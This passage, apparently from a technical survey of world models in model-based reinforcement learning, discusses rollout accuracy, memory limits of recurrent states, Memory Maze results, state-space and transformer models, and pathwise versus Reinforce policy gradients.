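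High rollout scores did not correspond to successful control. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could solve tasks from images despite poor rollouts. LeWorldModel scored 96.7 per cent after 10 steps from images but earned a reward of only 151, against 757 with the physical state as input. Its rollouts from images were accurate for less time than it takes to swing up the pole. In a single TD-MPC2 agent trained on 30 tasks, reward and 30-step LRC were uncorrelated across tasks (correlation −0.11).

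One explanation is that the policy and value networks make up for a poor dynamics model. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy networks and planned with its latent dynamics alone, the agents that learned from images lost most of their reward on the two systems where their rollouts were poor. DreamerV3's critic may also make up for errors in its dynamics model, but they did not run this test on DreamerV3.

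LRC has limits. It measures each model against its own inferred states, so a model whose latent state contains almost no information can score well. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also scored the models on physical quantities decoded from their latent states, which ranked them similarly (correlation 0.81). The random actions may also have led to situations that an agent rarely visits once it has learned the task, which would lower a model's LRC score without harming control. The results show that good control doesn't always require accurate rollouts, but all three systems are tiny and deterministic, so the results can't be used to estimate rollout accuracy in Atari or Minecraft.

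### A walking robot that ignores friction

A rollout can look plausible and still leave out important physics. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, using a DreamerV3 agent that had learned to make a simulated two-legged robot walk. They varied the ground friction from 0.1 to 1.7 times its normal value. Below 0.2, the robot in the simulator slipped so much that its reward fell to less than half the normal level. In each test, the model received five observations and then imagined the rest of a 64-step (1.6-second) rollout.

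Schäfer and colleagues measure the squared gap between the torso's next height and vertical speed and the values they would have if the torso kept moving at its current speed. In real walking, this measure spikes whenever a foot lands. In the real simulator, it rose as friction fell, with a slope of −0.22 on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold drop in friction raised it by about two thirds. In DreamerV3's rollouts the slope was −0.009, indistinguishable from zero, and two further training runs gave the same result. The measure did change in the rollouts when the researchers added noise to the joint angles, so the flat slope was not simply due to an insensitive measure.

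A model trained only on normal ground has no data on changes in friction, so it cannot be expected to predict slipping. Schäfer and colleagues therefore trained another agent on ground whose friction varied between episodes. Its imagined rollouts were still flat, with a slope of −0.026, but the real slope also shrank, to −0.114, and the confidence interval for the difference between the two slopes included zero. Five observations also cover only 125 milliseconds, less than one full stride, and may not reveal how slippery the ground is. Even an ideal model might then predict the same average ground every time. A longer stretch of real observations would show whether the model cannot represent friction or had too little data to detect it.

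### An obstacle that fades from imagination

Kwon and colleagues tracked whether there is an obstacle ahead, rather than averaging over the whole state. In their RSSM for the CARLA driving simulator, the obstacle signal weakened after one imagined step, and they then applied the same classifier up to 15 steps deep. Each rollout started from the posterior state at the moment the car met an obstacle and used the agent's planned actions. The table shows the classifier's AUC, which is the chance that it ranks a random obstacle sequence above a random clear one, so 0.5 is guessing. The last column shows the difference between the average scores of the obstacle and clear sequences.

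| State | AUC | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.85 | 4.89 |
| Prior, 1 step | 0.79 | 3.59 |
| Prior, 5 steps | 0.77 | 3.01 |
| Prior, 10 steps | 0.74 | 2.54 |
| Prior, 15 steps | 0.71 | 2.11 |

The difference in scores shrank by 57 per cent over 15 steps, and almost half of that loss came at the first step. With 100 sequences in each group, sampling error is roughly 0.03 on each AUC, so the small drops between neighbouring rows could be noise, but the total drop of 0.14 is much larger than the sampling error.

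The planner could not use disagreement among the five transition networks to predict this at any depth. The disagreement had an AUC of 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15.

Kwon and colleagues also changed the planner's scoring to strongly favor states resembling clear roads. On posterior states, the new scores separated clear roads from obstacles by a wide margin, but the car still avoided none of the obstacles when it wasn't given their coordinates. This fits the idea that obstacle information disappears during imagination, since a planner can only act on what its imagined states contain.

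The evidence is limited because the study tested only one trained model, on three fixed routes with stationary obstacles. Another weakness is that the classifier was trained on posterior states. If its mismatch with the imagined states grows as the rollout drifts, that could explain the later decline as well as the first drop.

The third weakness is the lack of obstacle labels for the imagined steps. Kwon and colleagues labelled each sequence by what was in front of the car at the start. The simulator runs at 20 frames a second, so 15 steps last 0.75 seconds, and a car travelling at 72 kilometres an hour covers 15 metres in that time. If the planned actions took the car past the obstacle or into another lane, the model should predict a clear road and the score should fall. Labels that follow the imagined car would show whether the falling score is an error.

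### Better predictions, worse planning

A model that scores better on these measurements of rollout accuracy isn't always better for planning. Lambert, Amos and colleagues showed this in 2020 and called the problem objective mismatch. The model is trained to predict everything in the recordings, but planning requires it to rank actions correctly.

In the corridor, suppose one version of the model retains information about the lamp but gives heads a probability of 0.6. A later version gives heads the correct probability but has lost the information about the lamp. The better coin prediction lowers the loss by about 2 nats over 100 steps, and losing the lamp information raises it by only 0.125 nats at the door. The validation loss therefore improves by about 1.9 nats, while the robot's average reward falls from 1 to 0.5.

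In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock describe this happening in training. They recorded 872 episodes of people playing LunarLander, a game in which a small craft must land softly between two flags, and trained an RSSM on them for 500 passes through the data. They saved the model every five passes and tested each of the 100 versions in 20 real games. At each moment, a planner like PlaNet's used the model to search 25 steps ahead. Because the 20-game averages were noisy, they smoothed the results over seven neighbouring versions.

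In the main run, the smoothed return rose to 153 after 310 passes and collapsed after 380. The validation loss kept improving throughout. The collapse did not depend on the data or the settings, since other runs with the same data and settings stayed healthy. The same random seed even gave different outcomes on two graphics cards:

| Graphics card | Reward head reads | Highest return | Return at the end |
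|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | $h$ and $z$ | 168.0 | 157.6 |
| RTX 3080 | $h$ and $z$ | 99.0 | −31.9 |
| RTX 5090 | $z$ only | 143.0 | 124.1 |
| RTX 3080 | $z$ only | 107.7 | 15.1 |

The last two rows show a test of one possible cause of the collapse. Observations correct $z_t$ but not $h_t$, so a reward head that uses $h_t$ might learn to rely on uncorrected errors in $h_t$. Restricting the head to $z_t$ did not prevent the collapse.

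In a separate set of eight runs, five collapsed. None of eight runs collapsed on Reacher, an arm-control task whose reward depends almost entirely on the current observation. LunarLander's reward depends partly on the next observation and on events such as crashes, which the simulator tracks internally.

Smolyanskiy and Shock then looked for a warning sign they could measure without playing real games. They took 27 measurements of each saved model, including validation loss, open-loop errors for observations and rewards over 25 steps, and the model's sensitivity to small changes. They summarised each measurement over training by its mean, final value, largest fall and overall trend, which gave 108 candidates. They then checked whether any candidate tracked the collapses across 17 runs.

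With so many candidates and so few runs, some will correlate with the outcomes by chance. To allow for this, Smolyanskiy and Shock used a permutation test, which shuffles the outcomes among the runs and records the strongest correlation among all 108 candidates. No candidate passed. The best one, the trend in the error of the total predicted reward, had a correlation of 0.82 on the original runs but −0.17 and −0.09 on 12 new runs. That error fell during training in 10 of the 12 new runs, including some whose planning collapsed.

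The planner's behaviour was not a reliable warning sign either. Throughout training, the observations it imagined while following its plans were about as far from the training data in collapsing runs as in healthy ones. The return it predicted for those plans also exceeded the return it predicted for the recorded human actions by a similar amount in both. The only clear sign appeared in the worst collapse, where the return the planner predicted near the ground doubled while the actual return fell to −17.

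In imagination, all the models greatly underestimated the penalty for crashing. The reward for a crash is −100. The reward head predicted about −80 when the posterior included the crash observation, but only −7 to −10 in imagined rollouts without it. The planner therefore relied mostly on the small rewards for approaching the pad slowly and upright. Healthy runs had the same error, so it doesn't explain the collapse. Because crashes are rare, the error would barely change an average over all predicted rewards.

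Smolyanskiy and Shock had claimed the opposite in the first two versions of their paper. They introduced a measure, the reward observability fraction, which is the share of the reward head's sensitivity that lies in directions of the latent state that the next 25 observations can reveal. In one run it had a correlation of −0.71 with the planner's return, and they proposed using it to choose the best saved model without playing. They withdrew the claim because the correlation ranged from −0.71 to 0.79 across further runs, and because it changed when they rescaled the latent state, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

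They also withdrew a claim that an actor trained inside the RSSM beat one trained in the real game. They had used the same 100 games to pick each actor's best version and to score it. On new games, the RSSM actor's average fell from 217 to 190 and the other's from 193 to 184, leaving a gap between them that is well within noise. The RSSM actor still needed about 65 times less real experience.

The study shows that a falling 25-step error is not enough to choose a model for planning. It does not rule out every offline measure, because it covers only one game in depth and many of the 108 candidates are closely related. Smolyanskiy and Shock recommend running a small number of real episodes instead. A handful would be too few, because returns within one model's 20 games had a standard deviation of 80 to 120 points, which leaves an uncertainty of roughly 18 to 27 points in each average.

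## Vanishing gradients and what the recurrent state fails to remember

An imagined rollout can use only the information in its starting state. If the recurrent state no longer holds the lamp's colour at step 90 of the corridor, a rollout from there can't show which door gives the reward, even if it predicts every step correctly. The colour is missing because, when the world model was trained on recorded sequences, the gradient that should have taught the network to keep it either faded on its way back to the lamp or stopped before reaching it.

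### The gradient across time

Suppose the model predicts the wrong reward at step $T$, with loss $L_T$. To learn what the network should have stored at an earlier step $k$, training needs the derivative of that loss with respect to $h_k$. Each recurrent state is a function of the one before it, so the chain rule gives a product:

$$\frac{\partial L_T}{\partial h_k}=\frac{\partial L_T}{\partial h_T}\;J_T\,J_{T-1}\cdots J_{k+1},\qquad J_t=\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}$$

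Each $J_t$ is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each number in $h_t$ with respect to each number in $h_{t-1}$. In an RSSM it has two parts, because $h_{t-1}$ affects $h_t$ directly through the GRU and also through the sample $z_{t-1}$, which is drawn from a posterior that depends on $h_{t-1}$.

If every Jacobian shrinks the gradient to 0.9 times its size, only $0.9^{64}$, or about 0.1 per cent, is left after 64 steps. After the 99 steps between the corridor's door and its lamp, 0.003 per cent is left. A factor of 1.1 would enlarge the gradient about 450 times over 64 steps. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi described this problem in 1994, in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent Is Difficult*, and Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio returned to it in 2013. Training an actor by backpropagating through imagined steps involves a similar product of Jacobians, over predicted states instead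 of recorded ones.

Clipping can control an exploding gradient, but simple rescaling cannot fix a vanishing one. The weight update sums the contributions from all earlier steps, and rescaling that sum leaves each step's share unchanged. If contributions are otherwise equal but are multiplied by 0.9 for each step back, the latest ten steps supply about 65 per cent of the total and those more than 32 steps back supply about 3 per cent.

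Much the same matrices determine how an error in the state carries forward through a rollout. If a model shrinks every disturbance by a tenth at each step, its rollout errors are short-lived, but its gradients fade at least as fast. To remember the lamp, the network needs some direction in its state along which disturbances keep nearly the same size from step to step, and an error along that direction will persist too.

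### What the gates can do

The GRU's update gate provides such a direction. Differentiating the GRU's equations gives

$$J_t=\mathrm{diag}(1-u_t)+\text{terms that shrink with }u_t$$

so a unit whose gate is nearly closed passes the gradient back almost unchanged. The gradient then fades at the same rate as the stored value, so a gate value of 0.01 preserves enough of it to span the corridor and a value of 0.1 does not.

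The network still has to learn to close the gate. A gate whose input is zero sits at 0.5, which leaves 0.1 per cent of the gradient after ten steps, so an untrained GRU gets almost no signal about distant facts. It may learn gradually, holding information for five steps and then for ten, if the task rewards short memories along the way, but the corridor task does not.

Some evidence suggests that this matters in practice. In *Mastering Memory Tasks with World Models*, Samsami, Zholus and colleagues (2024) tested DreamerV3 on two tasks from BSuite, a collection of small diagnostic environments on which DreamerV3 had set the record. In one, the first observation determines the right action at the end of the episode. In the other, the first action determines a reward that arrives after a fixed delay. DreamerV3 learned both for gaps of up to 30 steps. Its usual training sequence is more than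 twice that long, so if they kept the default, the gradient could have reached the relevant step but was probably too weak to be useful. They did not measure the gradients, however, and other weaknesses of the agent could produce the same limit.

### Truncated backpropagation

The second obstacle is a training setting, truncated backpropagation through time. Backpropagating through an episode of thousands of steps takes too much memory, so programs cut recordings into chunks and stop the gradient at the start of each one. DreamerV3 starts each 64-step chunk from a saved latent state, which carries information from earlier chunks but passes no gradient back to them.

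In the corridor, any chunk that includes the lamp ends by step 64, so it can't include the door at step 100. The error at the door therefore contributes exactly zero to the weights' update at the lamp, and better gates can't change this. Vanishing may lessen as the network's weights improve, but truncation stays the same unless the chunks are made longer.

The network might still learn the task by luck. The lamp's colour enters the state through $z_1$, and a GRU with update gates of 0.1 would still hold roughly 2 per cent of that signal at step 37. A chunk running from there to the door could train the network to preserve the trace and use it. DreamerV3 also lets gradients from value prediction shape the state. Once the critic has learned that the trace matters, gradients from its predictions at step 64 can train the network to strengthen the trace in the earlier chunk. But this requires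 a usable trace to start with, and the objective doesn't directly reward forming one. The saved state may also be out of date, because an older version of the network computed it.

### A rollout with nothing wrong except its starting point

Suppose the model has lost the colour and is otherwise perfect. From step 90, its rollouts move the robot one position per step and show heads half the time. At the end, the reward head predicts 0.5 for either door, so an actor trained on these rollouts has no reason to prefer one door and will pick the wrong one half the time.

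The usual measurements would not detect that the state has lost the colour. The KL term shows no mismatch, because the prior matches the posterior at every step. The compounding ratio is 1, because feeding the model the true past doesn't improve its reward prediction. Latent rollout consistency can be 100 per cent, because the imagined and inferred states both lack the colour.

Shortening the rollout limits compounding error but doesn't help here, because a rollout that starts one step from the doors lacks information about the lamp, just like one that starts at step 60.

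### Memory Maze

*Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (Pasukonis, Lillicrap and Hafner, 2022) introduces a test for this kind of failure. The agent walks through a random maze with three to six coloured objects and sees only a first-person view. The border of the image shows which colour to find next. Touching the right object earns 1 point and sets a new target. Walls and objects stay in place for the whole episode, so an agent that remembers where they are scores faster. Episodes last 1,000 steps in the smallest maze and 4,000 in the largest.

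Pasukonis and colleagues trained two versions of DreamerV2 on chunks of 48 steps. The original version started every chunk from a zero state. The other replayed whole episodes in order and passed the final state of each chunk to the next. They also tested IMPALA, an agent without a world model. All agents trained for 100 million steps. The human scores come from one person who played ten episodes per maze size.

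| Player | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent given the full map | 34.8 | 58.0 | 74.5 | 87.7 |
| Human | 26.4 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| IMPALA | 23.4 | 28.2 | 27.5 | 17.7 |
| Dreamer, chunks start from zero | 28.2 | 20.4 | 11.6 | 4.1 |
| Dreamer, state carried over | 33.2 | 31.4 | 21.4 | 5.6 |
| Dreamer, state carried over, extra loss on object positions | 33.9 | 44.5 | 37.3 | 14.7 |

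Carrying the state over raised the score by half in the 11×11 maze and by more than 80 per cent in the 13×13 maze, although the gradient still stopped after 48 steps. The state's content is therefore useful even without a longer gradient path.

The agent in the bottom row has the same GRU and the same chunks, plus a loss on how well a small network can predict the positions of all objects from the state at every step. Its score in the 13×13 maze rose from 21.4 to 37.3, so the GRU had room for positions that the ordinary objective had not trained it to store. Truncation does little harm here, because every chunk now contains losses that depend on the positions, including at its first step. The equivalent in the corridor would be to make the model predict the lamp's colour at each step. The position loss isn't a fair way to train an ordinary agent, since the program must know where the objects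 are.

Tests on recorded data are consistent with this. Pasukonis and colleagues trained a GRU on image features, then measured how well a probe could predict the objects' positions from the GRU's state. In the largest maze, the probe's mean squared error was 34.9, compared with 64.8 for always guessing the average. When they used the probe's gradient to train the GRU as well, the error fell to 9.2 in the largest maze and from 7.8 to 0.3 in the smallest.

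Pasukonis and colleagues speculate that IMPALA leads in the two largest mazes because it keeps only what matters for the task, while Dreamer's world model is trained to store as much as possible. This is plausible and fits the gain from the extra loss. But IMPALA also trained on sequences of 100 steps, about twice as long as Dreamer's, which may account for some of its lead.

### Recurrences that fade slowly

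State-space models replace the GRU's gated update with a linear one:

$$x_t=A\,x_{t-1}+B\,u_t,\qquad y_t=C\,x_t+D\,u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the input, made from the previous stochastic state and action, $x_t$ is a hidden state, and $y_t$ is the output. The non-linear functions are between stacked layers, not inside the recurrence, so within a layer the Jacobian of $x_t$ with respect to $x_{t-1}$ is $A$ at every step, and the product over $n$ steps is $A^n$. Whether a gradient fades depends on the eigenvalues of $A$, which the designer can set before training. The best-known version, S4, initializes $A$ from matrices derived for compressing the history of a signal.

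Samsami and colleagues built the agent Recall to Imagine (R2I) on DreamerV3, using layers with step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1. For a component that decays at a rate of 1 per unit of time, those two step sizes give decay factors of about 0.999 and 0.905 per step, respectively. At 0.999, 37 per cent of the gradient remains after 1,000 steps.

A linear recurrence also lets a GPU compute all the hidden states of a sequence in parallel, whereas a GRU must compute them in order. This makes training on sequences of 1,000 steps practical. However, it requires removing $h_t$ from the posterior's inputs, because otherwise each $z_t$ could be computed only after the previous step. When Samsami and colleagues removed $h_t$ from DreamerV3's posterior and changed nothing else, its score in the Memory Maze did not fall, and its score in the standard version improved, although its images got worse.

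Transformers also avoid the long product, because attention connects each step directly to every earlier one. The path from a loss to a distant observation is therefore only as long as the number of layers. But the computation grows with the square of the sequence length, which in practice limits how many earlier steps a transformer can use.

Deng, Park and Ahn (2023), in *Facing Off World Model Backbones*, compared the three designs as world models, without an agent. They recorded a scripted policy touring every room of a maze twice. Given the first tour, each model predicted the images of the second from the actions alone. The RSSM was trained with truncated backpropagation. The transformer kept a cache of 128 earlier steps, which brought its speed and memory use closest to those of S4WM, the state-space model.

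| Model | Two rooms | Four rooms | Ten rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps watched, then predicted | 301, 200 | 501, 500 | 1,101, 900 |
| RSSM | 62.2 | 219.4 | 323.1 |
| Transformer, cache of 128 | 62.9 | 224.4 | 360.4 |
| Transformer, cache of 512 | not reported | 38.4 | 277.6 |
| S4WM | 27.3 | 44.0 | 224.4 |

The numbers are squared errors of the predicted images. When given the real images, all the models reconstructed them with an error below 3, so the reconstruction loss did not show how much they had forgotten.

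Lengthening the transformer's cache from 128 steps to 512 made it just long enough to cover the first tour of the four-room maze. This cut the transformer's error there by more than 80 per cent, to slightly below S4WM's. Much of S4WM's advantage in the main comparison thus comes from how many past steps it can use for a given amount of computation. All the models did badly in the ten-room maze, where the tour is 1,101 steps long.

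These errors mix forgetting with rollout drift. Deng and colleagues separate the two with another test, in an environment very like the corridor. A room at the left end of a hallway contains a coloured square, and the reward depends on reaching the square of the same colour at the right end. The hallway itself is full of distracting colours. When the hallway was 100 cells wide and the RSSM received every image, it predicted the reward correctly in 47.9 per cent of cases, no better than guessing. Its state had lost the colour before any imagination began. The transformer scored 100 per cent with images and 51.2 per cent in imagination, where it lost track of the agent's position. S4WM scored 100 per cent in both conditions.

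A network that reads only a model's output cannot use memory that stays in the hidden state. In a separate test on recorded Memory Maze data, a probe decoded the wall layout more accurately from the RSSM than from S4WM (95.0 per cent against 88.4 per cent in the smallest maze). Deng and colleagues suspect that S4WM's output describes mainly the present moment and that its memory sits in the hidden state, which is too large to probe. A variant with a smaller hidden state reached 98.3 per cent when that state was probed directly. Samsami and colleagues likewise found that R2I's actor did better on memory tasks when it received the hidden state $x_t$.

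### Longer sequences or a better architecture

R2I trains on sequences of 1,024 steps. After 400 million steps in the Memory Maze, its average scores on the four mazes, from smallest to largest, were 33.6, 52.0, 58.1 and 40.9. It beat the human player in the three smaller mazes and reached 60 per cent of the human score in the largest.

Samsami and colleagues also varied the training sequence length with the architecture fixed. On the BSuite task where the first observation determines the last action, R2I trained on 64-step sequences failed completely once episodes were longer than 64 steps, while R2I trained on 256-step sequences continued to succeed. In the Memory Maze, the score rose with every increase in sequence length, from 64 to 128, 256 and 1,024 steps. R2I's ability to remember beyond 64 steps therefore comes from training on longer sequences, which its architecture makes practical.

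The architecture's own contribution is visible at gaps below 64 steps. DreamerV3 handled gaps of 30 steps on that task, while R2I kept its score up to about the length of its short sequences. Even this comparison is confounded, because R2I also has a different posterior, different network sizes and a larger replay buffer.

A state-space layer doesn't guarantee good memory. R2I set new records on POPGym, a benchmark whose hardest tasks require an agent to repeat long lists of symbols. But a model-free agent with a state-space network had come last among the benchmark's 13 baselines, often because its training broke down numerically.

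### Storing the maze in the weights

Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026), in *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the architecture unchanged and continue training during the test. At the start of each episode, the agent copies its trained weights. After every action, it updates the copy on a batch drawn half from the current episode and half from old training data. The encoder and decoder stay frozen, while the actor and critic keep learning inside the updated model. The agent discards the copy when the episode ends.

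This avoids backpropagating through a long sequence. The agent can learn that turning left after the blue wall leads to the red object from a short sequence once it has walked there, so the recurrent state no longer has to store the whole map.

Burchi and colleagues tested the method on DreamerV3, R2I, and TWISTER, an agent with a transformer world model. Each entry gives the Memory Maze score without and with test-time learning, after 100 million training steps unless the row lists a different number.

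| Agent | Training sequence | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 64 | 32.7 → 32.5 | 33.0 → 37.8 | 22.1 → 32.5 | 6.0 → 7.9 |
| TWISTER | 1,024 | 28.2 → 30.6 | 33.5 → 42.1 | 29.7 → 42.3 | 23.1 → 31.5 |
| R2I | 1,024 | 32.5 → 32.3 | 45.9 → 47.8 | 45.9 → 53.0 | 20.3 → 29.3 |
| R2I, 400 million steps | 1,024 | 33.7 → 33.8 | 52.3 → 52.4 | 60.1 → 63.0 | 42.0 → 54.1 |

Without the method, DreamerV3 scores almost the same as DreamerV2 did in 2022, although DreamerV3's GRU has twice as many units. The changes that made DreamerV3 robust across tasks apparently did little for its memory.

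DreamerV3 differs from the other two agents in both architecture and sequence length, so the gap between them can't be credited to either one alone. TWISTER and R2I trained on sequences of the same length, and R2I is well ahead in the 11×11 and 13×13 mazes while TWISTER is slightly ahead in the largest. TWISTER also does no better than DreamerV3 in the 11×11 maze, despite training on sequences 16 times as long, so longer sequences alone don't guarantee a higher score. TWISTER's attention covers only the last 256 steps. Training time also matters, since R2I's score in the largest maze doubled between 100 and 400 million steps.

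The gains from test-time learning are easier to interpret because each agent is compared with itself. Burchi and colleagues used simplified two-dimensional mazes to check that extra computation was not the cause. In the largest maze, test-time learning raised DreamerV3's score from 46.2 to 185.0, while a human scored 201.0. With the same number of extra updates on old training data alone, DreamerV3 scored 47.0.

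The improvement also depends on the actor and critic. When Burchi and colleagues updated the world model but froze these two networks, DreamerV3 scored 47.8. They explain that the meaning of the latent states shifts as the world model learns, so the actor and critic must adapt. Some of the memory may also be stored in the actor's weights.

Test-time learning would not solve the corridor, because the lamp appears once and the only loss that depends on its colour comes at the door, when the episode is over. The method suits places that the agent visits repeatedly, and it is slow. An episode in the largest maze represents about 17 minutes of simulated time, but R2I takes 39 minutes to play it while learning.

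## Policy gradients through imagined steps

Dreamer agents train the world model on recorded steps and the actor on imagined ones. The gradients that fail to reach the lamp in the corridor example belong to the world model and run backward over recorded steps. The actor's gradient runs back through every imagined step in the first Dreamer agent, but through none in DreamerV3 as published. Vanishing gradients can therefore limit world-model training in both agents, but they can limit actor training across imagined steps only in the first.

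### Two estimates of one gradient

The actor, with weights $\theta$, draws each action from a distribution $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. To improve the actor, the program has to estimate how a small change in $\theta$ would change the average imagined return. The pathwise estimator does this by reparameterising the action, as PlaNet does with its Gaussian latents. The first Dreamer agent computes

$$a_t=\tanh\big(\mu_\theta(s_t)+\sigma_\theta(s_t)\,\varepsilon_t\big)$$

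where $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise and the tanh function keeps the action between −1 and 1. For any fixed noise, the return $R$ of a rollout is an ordinary function of the actions. The program can differentiate it through the critic, the reward head and the learned dynamics, back to each action and from there to the weights:

$$g_{\text{path}}=\sum_t \frac{\partial R}{\partial a_t}\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial\theta}$$

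Reinforce, which Williams published in 1992, doesn't differentiate the model at all. It makes an action more likely if the outcome was better than the critic expected, and less likely if it was worse:

$$g_{\text{reinforce}}=\sum_t \big(R^\lambda_t-v_t\big)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Subtracting the critic's estimate $v_t$ leaves the average gradient unchanged but makes single estimates less noisy.

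Suppose the action is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation 0.1, and the reward equals the action. The true gradient with respect to $\mu$ is 1. The pathwise estimate is 1 for every sample. The Reinforce estimate is $\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the standard normal noise used to sample the action, and it averages 1 but has a variance of 2. If a rollout contains 15 such actions and the return is their sum, the variance of the estimate for each action rises to 16, because the noise in the other 14 actions enters the same return. Reducing the typical error to 0.1 then takes 1,600 rollouts. The variance rises in the same way if a robot moves 15 joints at once. *Reparameterization Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that Reinforce needs less computation because it does not require a backward pass through the whole rollout.

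Now suppose the reward is 1 for a positive action and 0 for a negative one, and $\mu$ is 0. The reward is flat on both sides of the jump, so the pathwise estimate is 0 for every sample, although the true gradient is about 4, which Reinforce gives on average. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) states that the pathwise estimator is unbiased only if the return is continuous. Unbiased here means unbiased for the return inside the model, so if an RSSM overrates an action, both estimators push the actor towards it.

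Learned models add another problem, because training fits their predictions but not the slopes of those predictions. Suppose the reward head adds a ripple of $0.01\sin(100a)$ to the correct reward. The error never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 1. If the action has a standard deviation of 0.1, the ripple cancels on average, but it still adds about 0.5 to the variance of the pathwise estimate and only 0.005 to that of Reinforce.

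### Errors forward, gradients backward

Let $J_k$ be the derivative of imagined state $k$ with respect to the state before it. If the actions stay fixed, a small error $\delta_0$ in the starting state becomes, after $n$ steps,

$$\delta_n\approx J_n J_{n-1}\cdots J_1\,\delta_0$$

If $g_n$ is the derivative of a reward at step $n$ with respect to the state at that step, its derivative with respect to the starting state is

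$$g_0=g_n\,J_n J_{n-1}\cdots J_1$$

The same matrices carry errors forward and gradients backward through imagined steps, as they do through recorded ones. If every step scales the state by 0.9, about 21 per cent of both the starting error and the gradient remains after a 15-step rollout. If the factor is 1.2, both grow about 15-fold. Contracting dynamics therefore give stable predictions but weak learning signals, while expanding dynamics give strong learning signals but unstable predictions.

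Gradients can explode along one direction of the state and vanish along another in the same rollout. In the earlier example of a weight balanced on a rod, the tilt grows by about 17 per cent a step. But if the rod is tilted and swinging back at just the speed that would bring it to rest upright, the disturbance shrinks at the same rate. Over 15 steps, the growing disturbance increases about tenfold, while the shrinking one falls to about a tenth of its original size.

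A small gradient can be correct. If a disturbance dies out in the environment, an early action has little effect on a late reward. The gradient misleads the actor only if the model loses information that persists in the environment, such as whether the robot has pressed a switch.

The symmetry is exact only for smooth models and fixed actions. With categorical latents, the backward pass uses straight-through gradients, which can differ a lot from the effect of changing the sampled class.

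### Gradients through a chaotic simulator

*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) tested pathwise gradients in Brax, a differentiable physics simulator, with a neural network controlling a four-legged robot called Ant. The dynamics were exact, so there was no model error.

The loss changed smoothly with the network's weights over short rollouts but became jagged over long ones. Averaging over the randomness in the policy made the loss smooth again, but the variance of the gradient still grew exponentially with rollout length. If single-sample gradients grow by a factor of 1.2 per step while their average stays the same, the variance grows by a factor of 1.44 per step, and a 15-step rollout needs about 237 times as many samples for the same precision.

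Metz and colleagues traced the gradient's growth to the Jacobians. With randomly initialised policy weights, many eigenvalues were larger than 1 and the gradient exploded. When they multiplied the same weights by 0.01, many eigenvalues were close to 1 and the gradient did not explode. The simulator was the same, so the robot's behaviour also determines whether gradients explode.

They then trained the policy on 400-step episodes. Backpropagating through all 400 steps never produced a useful policy, despite an extensive search over combinations of gradient clipping and learning rate. When they cut the gradient every few steps, the robot lunged a short distance and stayed on its feet. Training failed every time they cut it only at long intervals, and the robot learned to walk only within a narrow range of intervals in between. The model-free agent PPO, which uses a variant of Reinforce, easily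 beat every policy trained with pathwise gradients.

*∇Mimic* (2026) shows why gradient clipping can fail. It trains a simulated humanoid robot with short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), which backpropagates through short stretches of a simulator and uses a critic to estimate later rewards. Every run hit exploding gradients. In three runs that recorded each sample's gradient, the largest gradient in the final update was at least 2.2 billion times the median, though even the 99.9th percentile had stayed flat until that update. Clipping the gradient of the whole batch would have shrunk every other sample's contribution to almost nothing.

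Collisions alone don't make gradients grow without limit. In *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (2026), a simulated chain hit a single wall, bounced once and moved away, and the spread of gradients across slightly different launches stopped growing. The paper also credits Parmas and colleagues with finding the variance problem in model-based policy search in 2018, three years before Metz and colleagues.

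These results are about simulators, and a learned model may be easier to differentiate. *PWM*, a method that extracts policies for many tasks from one pretrained world model, is based on the finding that a well-regularised world model can give a smoother optimisation landscape than the real dynamics. Metz and colleagues list learned models among the remedies, and note that many methods differentiate through only a few steps and use a value estimate for later rewards. The first Dreamer agent does this with 15 steps.

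### Why a transformer doesn't shorten the path

Ma, Ni and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* that a transformer usually doesn't give an actor better gradients, even though it connects each step of a recorded sequence directly to every earlier one. In a rollout, a transformer that reads the history of states and actions takes its own predicted states as input, so a gradient can go from a reward to an early action either directly or through every predicted state in between. Ma and colleagues prove that these longer routes can make the gradient grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the transformer's own derivatives are bounded.

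Their alternative, the Actions World Model, predicts each future state from the first state and the actions alone:

$$\hat s_{t+1}=g(s_1,a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

In an Actions World Model, no predicted state feeds into a later one, so the gradient passes only through the network $g$. The gradient grows at most with the cube of the horizon if $g$ is a self-attention layer, but it can still grow exponentially if $g$ is a recurrent network. Ma and colleagues also show that backpropagating through an ordinary one-step model is equivalent to using a recurrent Actions World Model.

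The cubic bound is tighter than the exponential one only for long rollouts. Ignoring constants, with a growth factor of 1.2, the exponential bound is about 15 after 15 steps, while the cubic bound is 3,375. The exponential bound becomes the larger of the two at about 70 steps.

Ma and colleagues tested the models on a double pendulum, a chaotic system in which the first action sets the starting angle and the reward depends on the final position. Gradients through the true dynamics and through the history-reading transformer grew exponentially with the horizon. Gradients through the transformer Actions World Model stayed stable, and the model's predicted return over 100 steps was smooth enough for gradient ascent. Policies trained through it outperformed those trained through every other model, across ten runs each.

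The experiments also included eight control tasks from Myriad, a collection with adjustable episode lengths. Only the transformer Actions World Model performed reliably as episodes grew longer. The one-step models, the recurrent Actions World Model and the history-reading transformer all struggled beyond 100 steps. At lengths of 20 and 100, the transformer Actions World Model also learned from fewer interactions than the model-free agent SAC and the Online Decision Transformer, which treats control as sequence prediction.

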